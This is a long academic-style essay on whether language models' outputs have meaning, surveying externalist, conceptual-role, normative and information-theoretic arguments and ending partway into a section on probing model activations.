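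Anyone who holds that language models' outputs are meaningless has to explain why people learn so much from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that readers supply an "ersatz" meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the text. Suppose a user asks whether any mammals can fly, and a chatbot outputs "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly." The user takes "bat" to mean the animal because only that reading answers the question. On their view, this reading is useful but can't be correct, because there is no fact about what "bat" means in the output.

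Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald have suggested that models' outputs have derived meaning, as photocopies do. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful even though the copier intends nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that the copier preserves Carson's words, while a model composes new sentences. They also imagine a community whose language, English\*, has the same sentences as English but very different meanings. A model trained on that community's texts could have the same weights as one trained on English, and produce the same outputs. They conclude that models do not respond to meaning. The example does show that weights alone cannot determine what an output means. But anyone who thinks words get their meanings from a community would expect this, and would hold that the two models' identical outputs mean different things.

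### Chains of use

Putnam argued for the community's role in 1975 with a thought experiment about Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps is a different compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Before anybody knew chemistry, a woman on Earth and her counterpart on Twin Earth could have had all the same beliefs about what they called "water". The woman's word still referred to H₂O and her counterpart's to XYZ, because those were the liquids their communities had been using the word for. Philosophers who accept such conclusions are called externalists because they hold that reference depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind.

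A speaker can also rely on experts. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but if one of them points to an elm and says "This is a beech", the statement is false. "Beech" refers to beeches when that person uses it because other people know which trees are beeches.

Saul Kripke gave a similar account of names. Parents name a baby, other people learn the name from them, and it passes from speaker to speaker. Someone who learns the name this way can use it to refer to that person while knowing little about them. Peano was one of Kripke's examples. Many people have heard only that Peano discovered the axioms of arithmetic that bear his name, but Richard Dedekind discovered them first. If a name referred to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs, these people would be referring to Dedekind when they said "Peano".

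In Mandelkern and Linzen's example, the speaker knows even less. Luke has read only one sentence about Peano: "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." In fact, Kurt Gödel proved this. But when Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, so reading one false sentence was enough to let him refer to Peano.

Now suppose a model trains on the same sentence and produces a similar one. Like Luke, the model has never met Peano and has no true beliefs that single him out. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the model's training text is more than a row of symbols, because its words have histories of use that can connect them to their referents even if the model has no access to those histories. The connection depends on whether the model belongs to a community whose use of "Peano" leads back to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen count a model's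 ordinary conversation as evidence that it does, though they don't claim to prove it.

They also describe Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. If he learned to write sensible messages on it, most people would presumably accept that he could refer to Peano. But Izzy differs from a model in an important way, because he has desires and intentions. He might write "Get me out of here!" because he wants to get out.

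Kripke himself thought that a chain of use continues only if each person who learns a name intends to use it for the same thing as the speaker he learned it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark does not meet this condition. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, concludes that Kripke's theory does not easily show that models' words refer. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention must be undemanding enough for a child to have it, and they leave open whether a model can. Training pushes a model to use "Peano" as other people do, but whether that amounts to an intention is the same dispute that Hattiangadi and Schoubye's second premise raised.

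Ostertag also argues that history alone cannot select a referent. People on Earth have used "water" around H₂O and never around XYZ, which helps explain why the word refers to H₂O and not XYZ. But every molecule of water contains an oxygen atom, so people have also always used the word around oxygen, and its history can't explain why it doesn't refer to oxygen. Relying on chemists doesn't solve the problem, because even they don't use the word for one precise substance. A chemist who needs a warm bath to control a reaction's temperature will accept water that she might reject for an experiment sensitive to isotopes. Peano's name raises a similar difficulty, because whoever named him as a baby was also in the presence of his left hand and, as in Quine's rabbit example, a brief stage of his life.

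This is a good objection to the claim that reference consists only of history. It is weaker when applied to models, because people settled what "water" refers to long before models existed. Establishing the word may have required those people's interests and intentions, but a later user may not need to establish it again. Ostertag agrees that a model's words could in principle refer if models had the right intentions, or if passing on a word didn't require them, but doubts that either is true. Koch is more confident, and uses a theory based on Kripke's to argue that models can use names and words for natural kinds with their usual reference.

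Baggio and Murphy reply to Mandelkern and Linzen from an internalist position, which explains meaning by what happens in the minds of language users. They think the argument from causal history covers only a narrow class of words. They suggest that "democracy", "love" and "mathematics" would trace back to concepts rather than objects or events. In "Peano proved theorems about arithmetic", only "Peano" traces back to a particular person. Words such as "here" and "us" are also difficult, since a model has no obvious location and belongs to no obvious group.

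They also follow the philosopher P. F. Strawson in holding that people, not words, refer to things. Luke's message and the ants' trail would give a reader the same data, and she treats them differently only because she assumes that Luke was trying to tell her something. Baggio and Murphy imagine a model trained only on photographs of ant trails that accidentally spell English sentences. Even if it became as fluent and accurate as a model trained on Wikipedia, they think it obvious that this would tell us nothing about reference. But Mandelkern and Linzen could welcome the example, because their theory implies that the ant-trail model's words would not refer, since no chain of use lies behind them. If the model trained on Wikipedia seems different, that must be because of its history.

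Baggio and Murphy end with a compromise. A model's summary of a physics paper can be about electrons even if neither the model nor its words refer to them, because the text is about whatever it would be about if a person had written it. Readers could then call "Peano taught in Bologna" false without deciding whether the model is a speaker, so this account gives them everything that reference would for checking facts.

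### Conceptual role, tested on "prime number" and "red"

Piantadosi and Hill give reference a smaller role in meaning. People understand "aphid-sized accordion" although none exist, and "perpetual motion machine" although none can exist. If meaning lies mainly in relations between concepts, the Peano sentence has meaning for a model whose internal states for "Peano", "proved" and "theorem" relate to one another much as a person's concepts do. Such a model would label "at least one statement about arithmetic has a proof" true and "Peano was a kind of triangle" false.

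Piantadosi and Hill think a model can learn these relations from text because people's concepts shaped what they wrote. They compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, which is possible because gravity causes those movements.

"Prime number" is a nearly ideal case for this view. A prime is a whole number greater than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that theories of conceptual role traditionally require sensitivity to inference and to how concepts combine. A system with the concept should therefore be able to work out that 91 is not prime because it is 7 × 13, that 2 is the only even prime, and that there is no largest prime. It isn't enough for the embedding of "prime" to be near those of "odd" and "divisor". Text can supply the definition, the proofs and as many examples as needed, so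 perception and physical action seem to add nothing.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that inference alone is not enough to give even the word "and" its meaning. A person who uses "and" correctly will infer "A and B" from "A" and "B", and will infer each of those from "A and B". An electronic AND gate has a matching pattern, and so does a lamp that lights only when two switches are on, but nobody thinks the lamp is making a statement. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that "and" expresses a logical connection only if the sentences it joins already express claims.

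The example is convincing for a single connective, but Piantadosi and Hill hold that a symbol means AND only if it interacts in the right way with symbols for TRUE and FALSE in a wider system, which the lamp lacks. Larger structures can still have more than one interpretation. If "one" stood for 2, "two" for 4, "three" for 6 and so on, and "times" changed to match, every theorem about primes would remain true. This may be harmless for numbers, since on one well-known view a number is just a position in a sequence.

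A text-only model can link the word "red" to blood, tomatoes and stop signs, place it closer to orange than to green, and infer that a card that is red all over is not green all over. But it can't pick the red card out of a pile. Piantadosi and Hill accept that something is missing, but they treat physical appearance as only one part of the word's conceptual role. They compare the model to people who talked about water before anyone knew its chemical composition. The word already had meaning for those people, and the discovery that water is H₂O enriched the concept.

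How serious the gap is depends on what a conceptual role includes. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that even theories based on inference must include some interaction with the world, both in the step from seeing a cat to calling it one and in the step from hearing words to acting on them. If these steps are part of the role of "red", a text-only model lacks a part that most people would consider central. Blind people's skilful use of colour words suggests that the other parts still matter a good deal.

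Names cause a different problem. Piantadosi and Hill say that a person whose concepts are related in the right way can determine what a word refers to. Yet Luke's only substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel, and the two women on Earth and Twin Earth associate "water" with the same things although their words refer to different liquids. Piantadosi and Hill could add "the man other people call Peano" to the conceptual role, which would give the right referent for Luke. But this works only because other people's use of the name traces back to Peano. Conceptual role therefore seems to explain the meaning of "prime number" well and that of "red" incompletely, and to explain that of "Peano" only when combined with causal history.

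### Use, norms and commitment

Gubelmann (2024) argues in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need* that the symbol grounding problem arises only if one assumes a questionable theory of meaning. He traces the problem to the view that the mind is a computer, and especially to the philosopher Jerry Fodor's proposal that people think in an inner language of symbols. Nobody is aware of these symbols or has taught anyone to use them, so it is reasonable to ask what connects them to the world. English words are different because people use them in public and correct one another's mistakes.

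Gubelmann contrasts correspondence theories of meaning with pragmatic ones. Correspondence theories treat language as a system of symbols whose expressions have meaning because something maps them to things that are not language. On a pragmatic theory, language is a social practice, and the practice's norms for using expressions correctly give them meaning. A full description of how people use "Peano", including when they would object to a use of it, would then leave no further connection between the word and the world to look for. Language models also don't compute with Fodor's inner symbols, so Gubelmann concludes that the symbol grounding problem does not apply to them.

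Gubelmann distinguishes this philosophical problem from engineering problems by asking whether a problem would disappear if theorists thought about it differently. A robot that can't find a stick still won't find it after its designers change their theory of meaning. The test is useful, but some of what worried Harnad seems to be an engineering problem, because many norms for using words involve things as well as other words. The norms for "prime number" rarely require anyone to look at anything, but when a person breaks a norm by calling a green card "red", somebody usually has to look at the card to notice. A text-only model can follow the norms for discussing red things in their absence, but not the norms for describing the card on the table.

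Following patterns of correct use may not be enough for understanding, even on a pragmatic theory. In a talk the same year, Gubelmann said that models can learn the regularities that people produce by following norms, and saw no limit in principle to how well models could perform. But Gubelmann also said that on the philosopher Robert Brandom's version of the theory, models do not understand meaning.

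Brandom argues that asserting something means taking on a commitment. A historian who writes "Peano proved theorems about arithmetic" has to give reasons if someone doubts it, accept what follows from it, and withdraw it if it proves false. Other people gain the right to repeat the claim and refer doubters to her. In his view, the sentence's meaning consists of what it commits a person to and what would entitle them to say it.

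Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, applies this to chatbots. When a person talks with a language model, only the person judges whether a sentence is correct, and only people are accountable for it. Whether the sentence counts as a reason, a piece of evidence or something else depends on how people take it up. On this view, a false sentence from a model is fluent text that nobody was entitled to assert, rather than a failure of the model's reasoning. Fenoglio holds that more capable models would not change this, because it depends on the models' position in a human practice.

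In 2024 a Canadian tribunal treated a chatbot this way when it ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom the airline's chatbot had misinformed about refunds. The tribunal held the airline responsible, rejecting its suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

Chatbots give reasons when users challenge them, and often withdraw mistakes, but Fenoglio argues that no behaviour of this kind can amount to a commitment. To undertake a commitment, a speaker must belong to a practice in which others can sanction her and she bears the consequences of being wrong. A model bears no such consequences when a conversation ends. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system such a position.

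This is a plausible account of what it takes to assert something, but a sentence can have meaning without anybody asserting it. Readers understand "My uncle has lost his umbrella" in a phrasebook, although its author is not committed to anything about an uncle. Brandom could say that the sentence gets its meaning from what people would commit themselves to by using it. The Peano output could have meaning in the same way, even if the model has not claimed anything.

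### The model as a speaker

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who reject the idea that a model's words are like sentences in a phrasebook, first defended a purely causal theory. On this theory, a name can refer to the main source of the information a system received about it in training, and no intentions are needed. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. If a famous boxer were the main source of the information a bank's chatbot received about that name, the chatbot would be referring to the boxer even when it told another Muhammad his credit score. Cappelen and Dever would need to explain how the surrounding conversation selects the right man, as it usually does when people use a common name. The model's different internal states for different uses of the name might help explain this.

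In 2025 Cappelen and Dever went further with their Whole Hog Thesis. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* quotes their claim that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent—on par with humans", with knowledge, beliefs and desires. They start from everyday observations, such as that ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions, rather than from how it computes. They then argue that these abilities and mental states go together, because answering a question normally requires knowing something, knowing involves believing, and acting involves intending. If they are right, models have the intentions that Hattiangadi and Schoubye require, and "Peano proved theorems about arithmetic" can be a model's own assertion.

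The argument's starting point is open to question. People also say that a ticket machine tells them the fare, but nobody infers that it has beliefs about trains. Cappelen and Dever can reply that a chatbot does far more than a ticket machine, since it explains, rephrases and responds to unexpected objections. That makes it more reasonable to use the same words for a chatbot as for a person. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye could accept all of these observations about chatbots' output and still deny that chatbots answer questions in the sense that requires knowledge. Evidence about the internal states behind the output would help to decide between the two views, but it would not settle Fenoglio's objection, which is about accountability.

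Adding sensors to a model would matter more under some of these theories than others. A camera would let a model connect "red" with red cards, but it wouldn't by itself supply intentions or make the model accountable for what it outputs. Under selection-based theories such as Coelho Mollo and Millière's, sensors are also not enough without the right learning history. The table applies the four theories to a stored text, such as a saved article about Peano, and to two kinds of model, and shows whether any meaning would be original or derived.

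| Theory | Stored text | Text-only model | Model with sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker's intention | Yes, derived from the author's intentions | No, if models lack intentions, though readers supply an ersatz meaning; original if they have them | The same, since sensors alone do not supply intentions |
| Community and causal history | Yes, derived from the community's use of the words | Probably for names and natural kinds, derived from the community, as Luke's use of "Peano" is | The same for inherited words; possibly original for things the model names itself |
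| Conceptual role | Derived only, since the text draws no inferences | Original if the model has the right internal relations; nearly complete for "prime number", partial for "red" | Original on the same condition, and more complete for "red" |
| Norms and commitment | Yes, derived from human practice | Derived only, since people bear all the commitments | Derived only, unless the model gains a position in which it can bear commitments |

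## How much meaning can be learned from text alone

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) imagine two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns. In time it can predict B's replies with great accuracy. It then cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

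The octopus handles small talk well, because its replies only have to fit the conversation. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B's turned out, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", since B often said that when A wrote about similar things. Then a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and asks B how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller think the octopus would fail to help, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with actual bears or sticks.

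The story illustrates an argument with three premises:

1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic forms and something outside language.
2. A model that only learns to predict text receives nothing but forms.
3. Forms alone do not give a learner enough evidence to work out the relation.

If all three are true, such a model cannot learn meaning.

The "something outside language" in the premise about what meaning is refers mainly to what a speaker intends to communicate. Anyone who identifies meaning with conceptual role would reject this premise. Bender and Koller reply that relations among forms leave out what people use language for.

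Bender and Koller's premise about training data was true of the models they discussed, such as GPT-2, but most current chatbots also learn from images or from people's judgments of their answers. Bender and Koller allow that a model could conceivably learn meaning from such additional data, to the extent that it reflects what people intended. Their argument therefore applies to learning from text alone, not to every system called a language model.

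Most of the dispute is about whether forms provide enough evidence. Bender and Koller argue that more text wouldn't help, because people keep finding new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But a learner can also find general rules, which any workable rulebook for the Chinese room would need. In 2019 Bender and Koller typed A's plea for help against the bear into GPT-2, which answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give sensible advice. Their training usually includes more than text, so this doesn't refute the argument, but it suggests that the bear is a poor test. Good advice about sticks consists of words, and a model that has read survival guides has far more evidence to learn from than an octopus that has overheard two people. The octopus's inability to pick out a coconut from a row of objects is better evidence for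 Bender and Koller, because hearing more conversation wouldn't let it see a coconut.

In another example, Bender and Koller imagine a model trained on English text and, separately, on a large collection of photographs without captions. Someone then shows it a picture and asks how many of the dogs are jumping. They call this test ridiculous because nothing in the training connects the words with the pictures. But the task may not be completely hopeless, since Schnaus and colleagues later had some success matching images and words without paired examples.

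Bender and Koller also cite research on how children learn. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not pick up German, and toddlers learned a new word from an adult who was attending to the same object but not from an adult behind a screen. This is good evidence about children, but weaker evidence about a learner that reads trillions of words, which no child could do.

### Clues that writers leave behind

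Critics of the octopus argument reply that text contains indirect evidence about the world, because people tend to assert what they believe is true. Similarly, programmers mostly write checks that they expect to pass. A program might contain the line "x = 3" followed by "assert x == 3", which stops the program if x is not 3. A learner that reads enough programs like this could work out what "x = 3" does.

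Bender and Koller accept that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of a programming language in this way. But they say that the learner's developers would first have to equip it to recognise and interpret the tests, which would amount to giving it some grounding. This requirement seems too strict. A model that predicts code has to predict what comes after "==", and the most reliable way to do that is to work out the value of x, which it can do without being told that the line is a test. But it would still have learned only how one piece of code relates to another, and Bender and Koller require a relation to something outside language.

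### Stochastic parrots and a divided field

In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues gave this kind of scepticism its best-known slogan in the title of their paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* ("stochastic" means involving chance). The blog post *artificial nor intelligent* quotes their definition, in which a language model haphazardly joins sequences of words from its training data according to how likely they are to go together, but "without any reference to meaning". The paper also covered other risks, which Bender (2025) listed in a talk, including environmental harm, financial cost, biased and poorly documented training data, and machine-written text that misleads people.

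The phrase "stochastic parrot" combines a description with a conclusion. A model does produce text using probabilities and chance. The claim that it does so without reference to meaning is the conclusion of the octopus argument, and calling the model a parrot adds no evidence for it. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also points out that readers use their own knowledge of a language to make sense of any text. This explains how meaningless text could seem meaningful, but readers interpret letters from friends the same way, so it doesn't show that a model's text is meaningless.

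*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports the answers of 327 people who had published at least two papers at the main venues for natural language processing (NLP) in the previous three years. Of those who took a side, 51 per cent agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language, given enough data and computing power. The figure rose to 67 per cent for models that also learn from images, sensors or actions.

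Survey respondents defined "understand" for themselves, so some of the disagreement may have been about what the word means. The survey also covered only about 5 per cent of eligible researchers, and Americans were overrepresented. In the United States 61 per cent agreed, compared with 31 per cent in Europe, so agreement might have been below half in a more representative sample. Michael and colleagues finished collecting answers in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT was released, and the result is now mainly of historical interest.

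### Asking which expressions are equal

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, turned the reply about assertions into mathematics. They gave the learner more help than any real text would. It can consult an assertion oracle, an imaginary device that always answers correctly when asked whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. Here the context is the text before and after the expression. For expressions e and e′ in context κ,

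ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if e and e′ have the same value in κ, and 0 otherwise

The learner must turn each expression into a representation using a finite number of questions to the oracle. A second program, which cannot consult the oracle, then receives a context and the representations of two expressions, and must decide whether the expressions have the same value in that context. If it is always right, the learner has emulated the language's meaning.

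Emulation is possible for languages that are strongly transparent, meaning that an expression has the same value wherever it can occur. Arithmetic is like this, since "2+6" is 8 in any longer sum. To represent an expression, the learner goes through every possible string in order of length, asks the oracle whether each one equals the expression, and stops at the first that does. The position of that string in the list is the representation.

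Suppose the language has only the ten digits and a plus sign. The list starts with the empty string at position 0, then "0" at position 1, "1" at position 2, and so on. For "2+6", the learner stops at "8", the first string with the same value, and returns its position, 9. It also returns 9 for "3+5", but 5 for "2+2". The second program only has to check whether two positions are the same. The search always ends, because at worst the learner reaches the expression itself. An expression of six characters could take nearly two million questions, but the proof only requires the number to be finite.

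This answers the claim that form can't provide enough evidence, but only for one kind of meaning. The learner can identify "2+6" and "3+5" as equal, but nothing connects its 9 to the number eight or to any group of eight things. A shuffled interpretation like Putnam's would give the same answers.

### A hidden number

Most languages are not strongly transparent. A program can set x to 2 in one place and 5 in another, and in English, what "she" and "here" refer to depends on context. Merrill and colleagues prove that when values can depend on context, emulation is sometimes impossible.

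Their example is a family of languages made up of very short programs. All the programs in one language share a constant, M, which may be any whole number or infinity, and the learner doesn't know its value. Some programs print whether a particular number n is less than M, and others print "True". For any n, the learner can ask the oracle whether "n is less than M" has the same value as "True".

Suppose it asks about many values of n, the largest of them 1,000, and the answer is always yes.

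| Value of n | Same value as "True" if M is 1,001? | Same value as "True" if M is infinite? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Yes | Yes |
| 1,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 1,001 | No | Yes |

The learner has received the same answers it would have if M were infinite, so it builds the same representations in both cases. Those representations will give the wrong result in one of the two languages when n reaches 1,001. Asking about 1,001 as well wouldn't help, because M might be 1,002. However many questions the learner asks, M could be just beyond the largest n it has tried.

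The same can happen in English. One text reads "There is a number. A thousand is less than it", and another reads "There is a number. Zero equals one." A reader has to know the number to tell whether the last sentences of such texts are true in exactly the same contexts. Merrill and colleagues compare M to a cryptographic key because anyone who has it can easily work out every program.

The proof depends on a very high standard, because emulation allows no errors. A learner that guesses infinity after testing every n up to a million will be right about all of those cases but still fails. The difficulty would disappear if n had a known upper limit. With a limit of a million, the learner could learn all it needs about M in about 20 questions by halving the range each time. These languages also lack a line that states the value of M, which an ordinary program would normally have.

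A person with eyes and hands who could learn about M only by asking these questions would be equally stuck, so the result doesn't depend on the learner having only text. Merrill and colleagues say their proof doesn't cover natural languages, which they expect to be harder because natural languages are more complex. That is plausible if the learner has to be perfect. If it only has to be right most of the time, the comparison is less clear, because natural texts are also full of repetition, explanation and definitions, which could help.

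### Reading entailment from probabilities

A year later, a second group led by William Merrill got a more positive result by considering the probabilities of texts. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is true, so "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat". *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) examines whether a model that gives the exact probability of every text could be used to detect entailment.

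They start with unrealistically simple speakers who choose at random from the sentences they believe. Imagine equal numbers of people with no cats, one cat and two cats. Each of them says two sentences, chosen from "I have no cats", "I have a cat" and "I have two cats". People with two cats can truthfully say either of the last two. The pairs that matter occur with these probabilities:

| Pair of sentences | Probability |
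|---|---|
| "I have two cats. I have a cat." | 1/12 |
| "I have two cats. I have two cats." | 1/12 |
| "I have a cat. I have two cats." | 1/12 |
| "I have a cat. I have a cat." | 5/12 |

After "I have two cats", a speaker is as likely to add "I have a cat" as to repeat the first sentence. After "I have a cat", a speaker is five times as likely to repeat it as to say "I have two cats", because everyone with only one cat can truthfully repeat it but can't truthfully claim two. In general, for speakers like these, x entails y exactly when p(xy) = p(xx). Someone could discover the entailment by counting pairs of sentences, without knowing what a cat is.

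Real people choose sentences to be informative, and hardly anyone says "I have two cats. I have a cat." The second theorem therefore concerns speakers who follow principles proposed by Grice. They prefer sentences that tell the listener more and that take less effort to say. For them, x entails y when

p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

where $ marks the end of a text. Each side compares how often speakers add y with how often they stop. If x entails y, then adding y after x tells the listener nothing new, just as saying y twice does, so the two ratios are equal. The authors later issued a correction, because the ratios can also be equal when y almost contradicts x.

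Estimating the probabilities of sentences by counting them would take an enormous amount of text. Merrill and colleagues estimate that four-word sentences would need about 10 billion training sentences, roughly what GPT-3 had, and ten-word sentences would need about 10¹⁷, ten million times as many. A language model can instead estimate the probability of a sentence it has never seen. In an artificial language with three possible situations and seven sentences, a simple model trained on up to 10 million texts separated entailed from non-entailed pairs better than chance. But Merrill and colleagues doubted that the neural models of the time could do this with English, because the test uses texts such as yy, in which the sentence y appears twice in a row. Such texts are so rare that training does little to make a model's estimates of their probabilities accurate.

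*Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with the original paper, applied the test to models from GPT-2 to the largest Llama 2, using collections of sentence pairs that people had already labelled. The score was the logarithm of the left side of the equation minus that of the right side, which should be close to zero for entailment and higher otherwise. The scores distinguished the two groups well above chance, and models that were better at predicting text generally did better on the broad collections. But entailed pairs had the higher scores, the reverse of what the theory predicted. The original version of the test worked better only for some constructions, such as sentences with "and" or "or".

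The likely reason is that people repeat themselves more than Grice's principles suggest. Merrill and colleagues searched books, news, reviews and other texts for sentences that followed from the five before them. The share of such sentences ranged from 0.24 per cent on Wikipedia to 1.88 per cent in a collection of news articles. By a cautious estimate, speakers who avoided redundancy would produce fewer than one such sentence in 20,000. Many of the sentences repeated a point for emphasis, as when a reviewer who had already complained about a lemon in a beer added, "Not an orange- a lemon." Others were summaries or conclusions. Errors in the models' probabilities could also have contributed to the reversal.

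These results count against the claim that predicting text teaches a model nothing about meaning, because the probabilities contain some information about entailment. But the researchers needed labelled examples to tell whether higher or lower scores indicated entailment. Someone without those examples would have followed the theory and got most of the answers backwards. This is another instance of the decoder problem, because the right rule for interpreting the probabilities depends on how people talk.

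Entailment is also a relation between sentences, so Putnam's shuffled interpretations would preserve it. The 2022 paper also proves that an ideal model's probabilities determine any other relation between meanings, as long as some text is more likely under one candidate meaning than under another. Putnam's cases don't meet that condition if every text is as likely under the shuffled interpretation as under the original.

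### What an utterance leaves to its context

Cheng and Cotterell are concerned with what a speaker intends on a particular occasion, and they allow the learner to be wrong some of the time. They use three variables: M is the meaning that the speaker intends, U is the utterance, and C is the context. Using Shannon's entropy, they divide the uncertainty that an utterance leaves about its meaning into two parts:

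H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The left side is how uncertain someone is about the meaning after receiving only the utterance. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains for someone who also knows the context. The last term is the information about the meaning that the context adds to the utterance.

Suppose a restaurant has eight tables and the cook shouts "Ready!" when a table's food is done. If all eight tables are equally likely, a person who hears only the shout has 3 bits of uncertainty about whose food is done. A waiter who can also see which of four counters the plates are on has only 1 bit of uncertainty, because each counter serves two tables. The context supplied the other 2 bits.

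From this, Cheng and Cotterell derive a limit on the probability p that any decoder finds the right meaning from the utterance alone. For n possible meanings,

p ≤ 1 − [H(M | U) − H₂(p)] / log₂(n − 1)

Here H₂(p) is the uncertainty about whether the decoder is right, which is at most 1 bit. In the restaurant example, H(M | U) is 3 bits and n is 8. The inequality then holds only when p is 1/8, so a decoder that receives only "Ready!" can't do better than a random guess. If the cook shouted the table number instead, H(M | U) would be zero and the inequality would allow perfect recovery.

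The decoder may use any representation of the utterance, including a language model's internal states. The limit doesn't depend on how much text the model has read, because a representation computed from "Ready!" can't contain more information about the table than the shout did. For the same reason, no computation can recover, without the key, a message encrypted with a one-time pad. In some of the artificial languages that Cheng and Cotterell use to check their result, the context is the key. Utterance 11, for example, stands for meaning 3 in context 2 and meaning 4 in context 3, and without the context it gives no information about which of ten meanings the speaker intended.

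A similar limit applies when meanings vary continuously, as colours do. Exact recovery is then too strict a requirement, so a guess counts as correct if it falls within a chosen distance of the right answer. The proof picks points in the space of meanings that are far enough apart that a correct guess identifies only one of them. This reduces the problem to choosing from a finite list, as with the tables.

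### Dropped pronouns and "Darkish red"

Mandarin speakers can drop a pronoun when the listener can infer it. After dinner with a friend, someone might ask the equivalent of "Have chewing gum?" to mean "Do you have chewing gum?" Cheng and Cotterell tested whether a decoder could tell which of 12 pronouns the speaker meant in 904,996 television subtitles. Each subtitle had one pronoun, which was dropped in about 20 per cent of cases.

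Cheng and Cotterell trained small networks to read the pronoun from the internal states of six models, three of which had also learned from images. A simple baseline, which copies the pronoun if it is there and otherwise guesses "I", was right 85 per cent of the time. The theoretical ceiling was 93 or 94 per cent (the paper gives both figures). None of the networks exceeded the ceiling, and none did much better than the baseline.

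Most of that 85 per cent comes from subtitles in which the pronoun is visible. Where it was missing, the baseline was right only about a quarter of the time, while the limit was about two thirds. The models fell well short of the limit, so the limit cannot explain the whole gap. The largest model had only 14 billion weights, and Cheng and Cotterell expect stronger models to come closer.

The ceiling is also only an estimate. Cheng and Cotterell count 13 possible forms, the 12 pronouns and a gap, which seems to leave out clues in the rest of the sentence. "Have chewing gum?" is a question, and people don't often ask others what they themselves have, so the missing pronoun is probably not "I". A model that used such clues well might beat the stated ceiling without contradicting the theorem, because the true H(M | U) would be lower than the estimate.

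The colour test uses records of a game in which two people see the same three coloured squares. One describes a target, perhaps as "Darkish red", so that the other can click on it. Cheng and Cotterell kept 38,975 rounds in which the listener chose correctly. They tested whether decoders could locate the target colour from the description, without the other squares. Each of the three dimensions of colour ran from 0 to 1, and a guess had to be within 0.2 of the target to count as correct. The estimated maximum accuracy was 70 per cent, and every model scored below that.

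This ceiling is also approximate, because it relies on a classifier that uses the models' own representations, and a better classifier would raise it. The task is also harder than the players' task. The listener only had to choose among three squares, so the speaker had no reason to convey an exact shade. A person can understand "Darkish red" and still imagine a slightly different red from the one the speaker saw.

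### From single utterances to long documents

A language model rarely receives one subtitle by itself. It usually has a whole conversation or document, and Cheng and Cotterell count earlier conversation as part of the context. The limit for an isolated utterance therefore doesn't apply directly to a model that reads the text around it. If D is the part of the context that is written down, their equation can be extended:

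H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; D | U) + I(M; C | U, D)

The middle term on the right is what the surrounding text contributes, and the last is what only the unwritten context can add. Reading D removes the middle term from a model's uncertainty. Suppose a written log in the restaurant shows that only four tables are still waiting, two at each of two counters. Someone who reads the log and hears "Ready!" has 2 bits of uncertainty instead of 3, and will guess right one time in four instead of one in eight. Seeing the counter would remove another bit, leaving one bit of uncertainty that even the waiter has.

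These experiments don't measure how large the last term is for ordinary documents, and it probably varies a great deal. People who write encyclopedia articles or novels expect their readers to be somewhere else, so they write down most of what those readers need. Subtitles, text messages and notes between colleagues rely far more on a shared situation. A conversation with a chatbot falls somewhere in between, because the user knows the model isn't in the room and can supply what is missing when an answer goes wrong. Cheng and Cotterell's model of communication covers only a single message in one direction, so it leaves out this kind of correction.

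Cheng and Cotterell also conclude that the limit restricts what a model can learn, because a system cannot learn what it cannot represent. This is true of the intended meaning of a particular utterance, but it doesn't follow that the limit applies to learning the language. Their decoders trained on utterances paired with the correct meanings, which the octopus never had, and still failed when the context was missing. A native speaker of Mandarin would face the same limit if she read "Have chewing gum?" on a scrap of paper. She would know what "you", "she" and "they" mean but might not know which one the writer meant.

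## Experiments on what text-trained models represent about the world

Even if a single message doesn't determine its own meaning, a model trained on trillions of words may have learned a lot about the world. To find out what it has learned, researchers look at its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network computes while processing a text. Unlike the model's weights, the activations change from one text to the next.

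Some experiments provide evidence of structure, meaning that relations among a model's internal states match relations among things, as distances on a map match distances between towns. Others provide evidence about reference, meaning what those states are about. Evidence of structure is easier to get, but it doesn't establish reference, as Putnam's shuffled interpretations illustrate.

### How a probe works

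To test whether a model's activations indicate that a sentence is about a bridge, researchers can run many sentences through the model, record the activations at one layer, and label each sentence "bridge" or "no bridge". They train a probe, a small classifier, to predict the labels from the activations, and test it on new sentences. Cheng and Cotterell used such probes to look for missing pronouns.

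The simplest probes are linear. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant:

score = w · x + b

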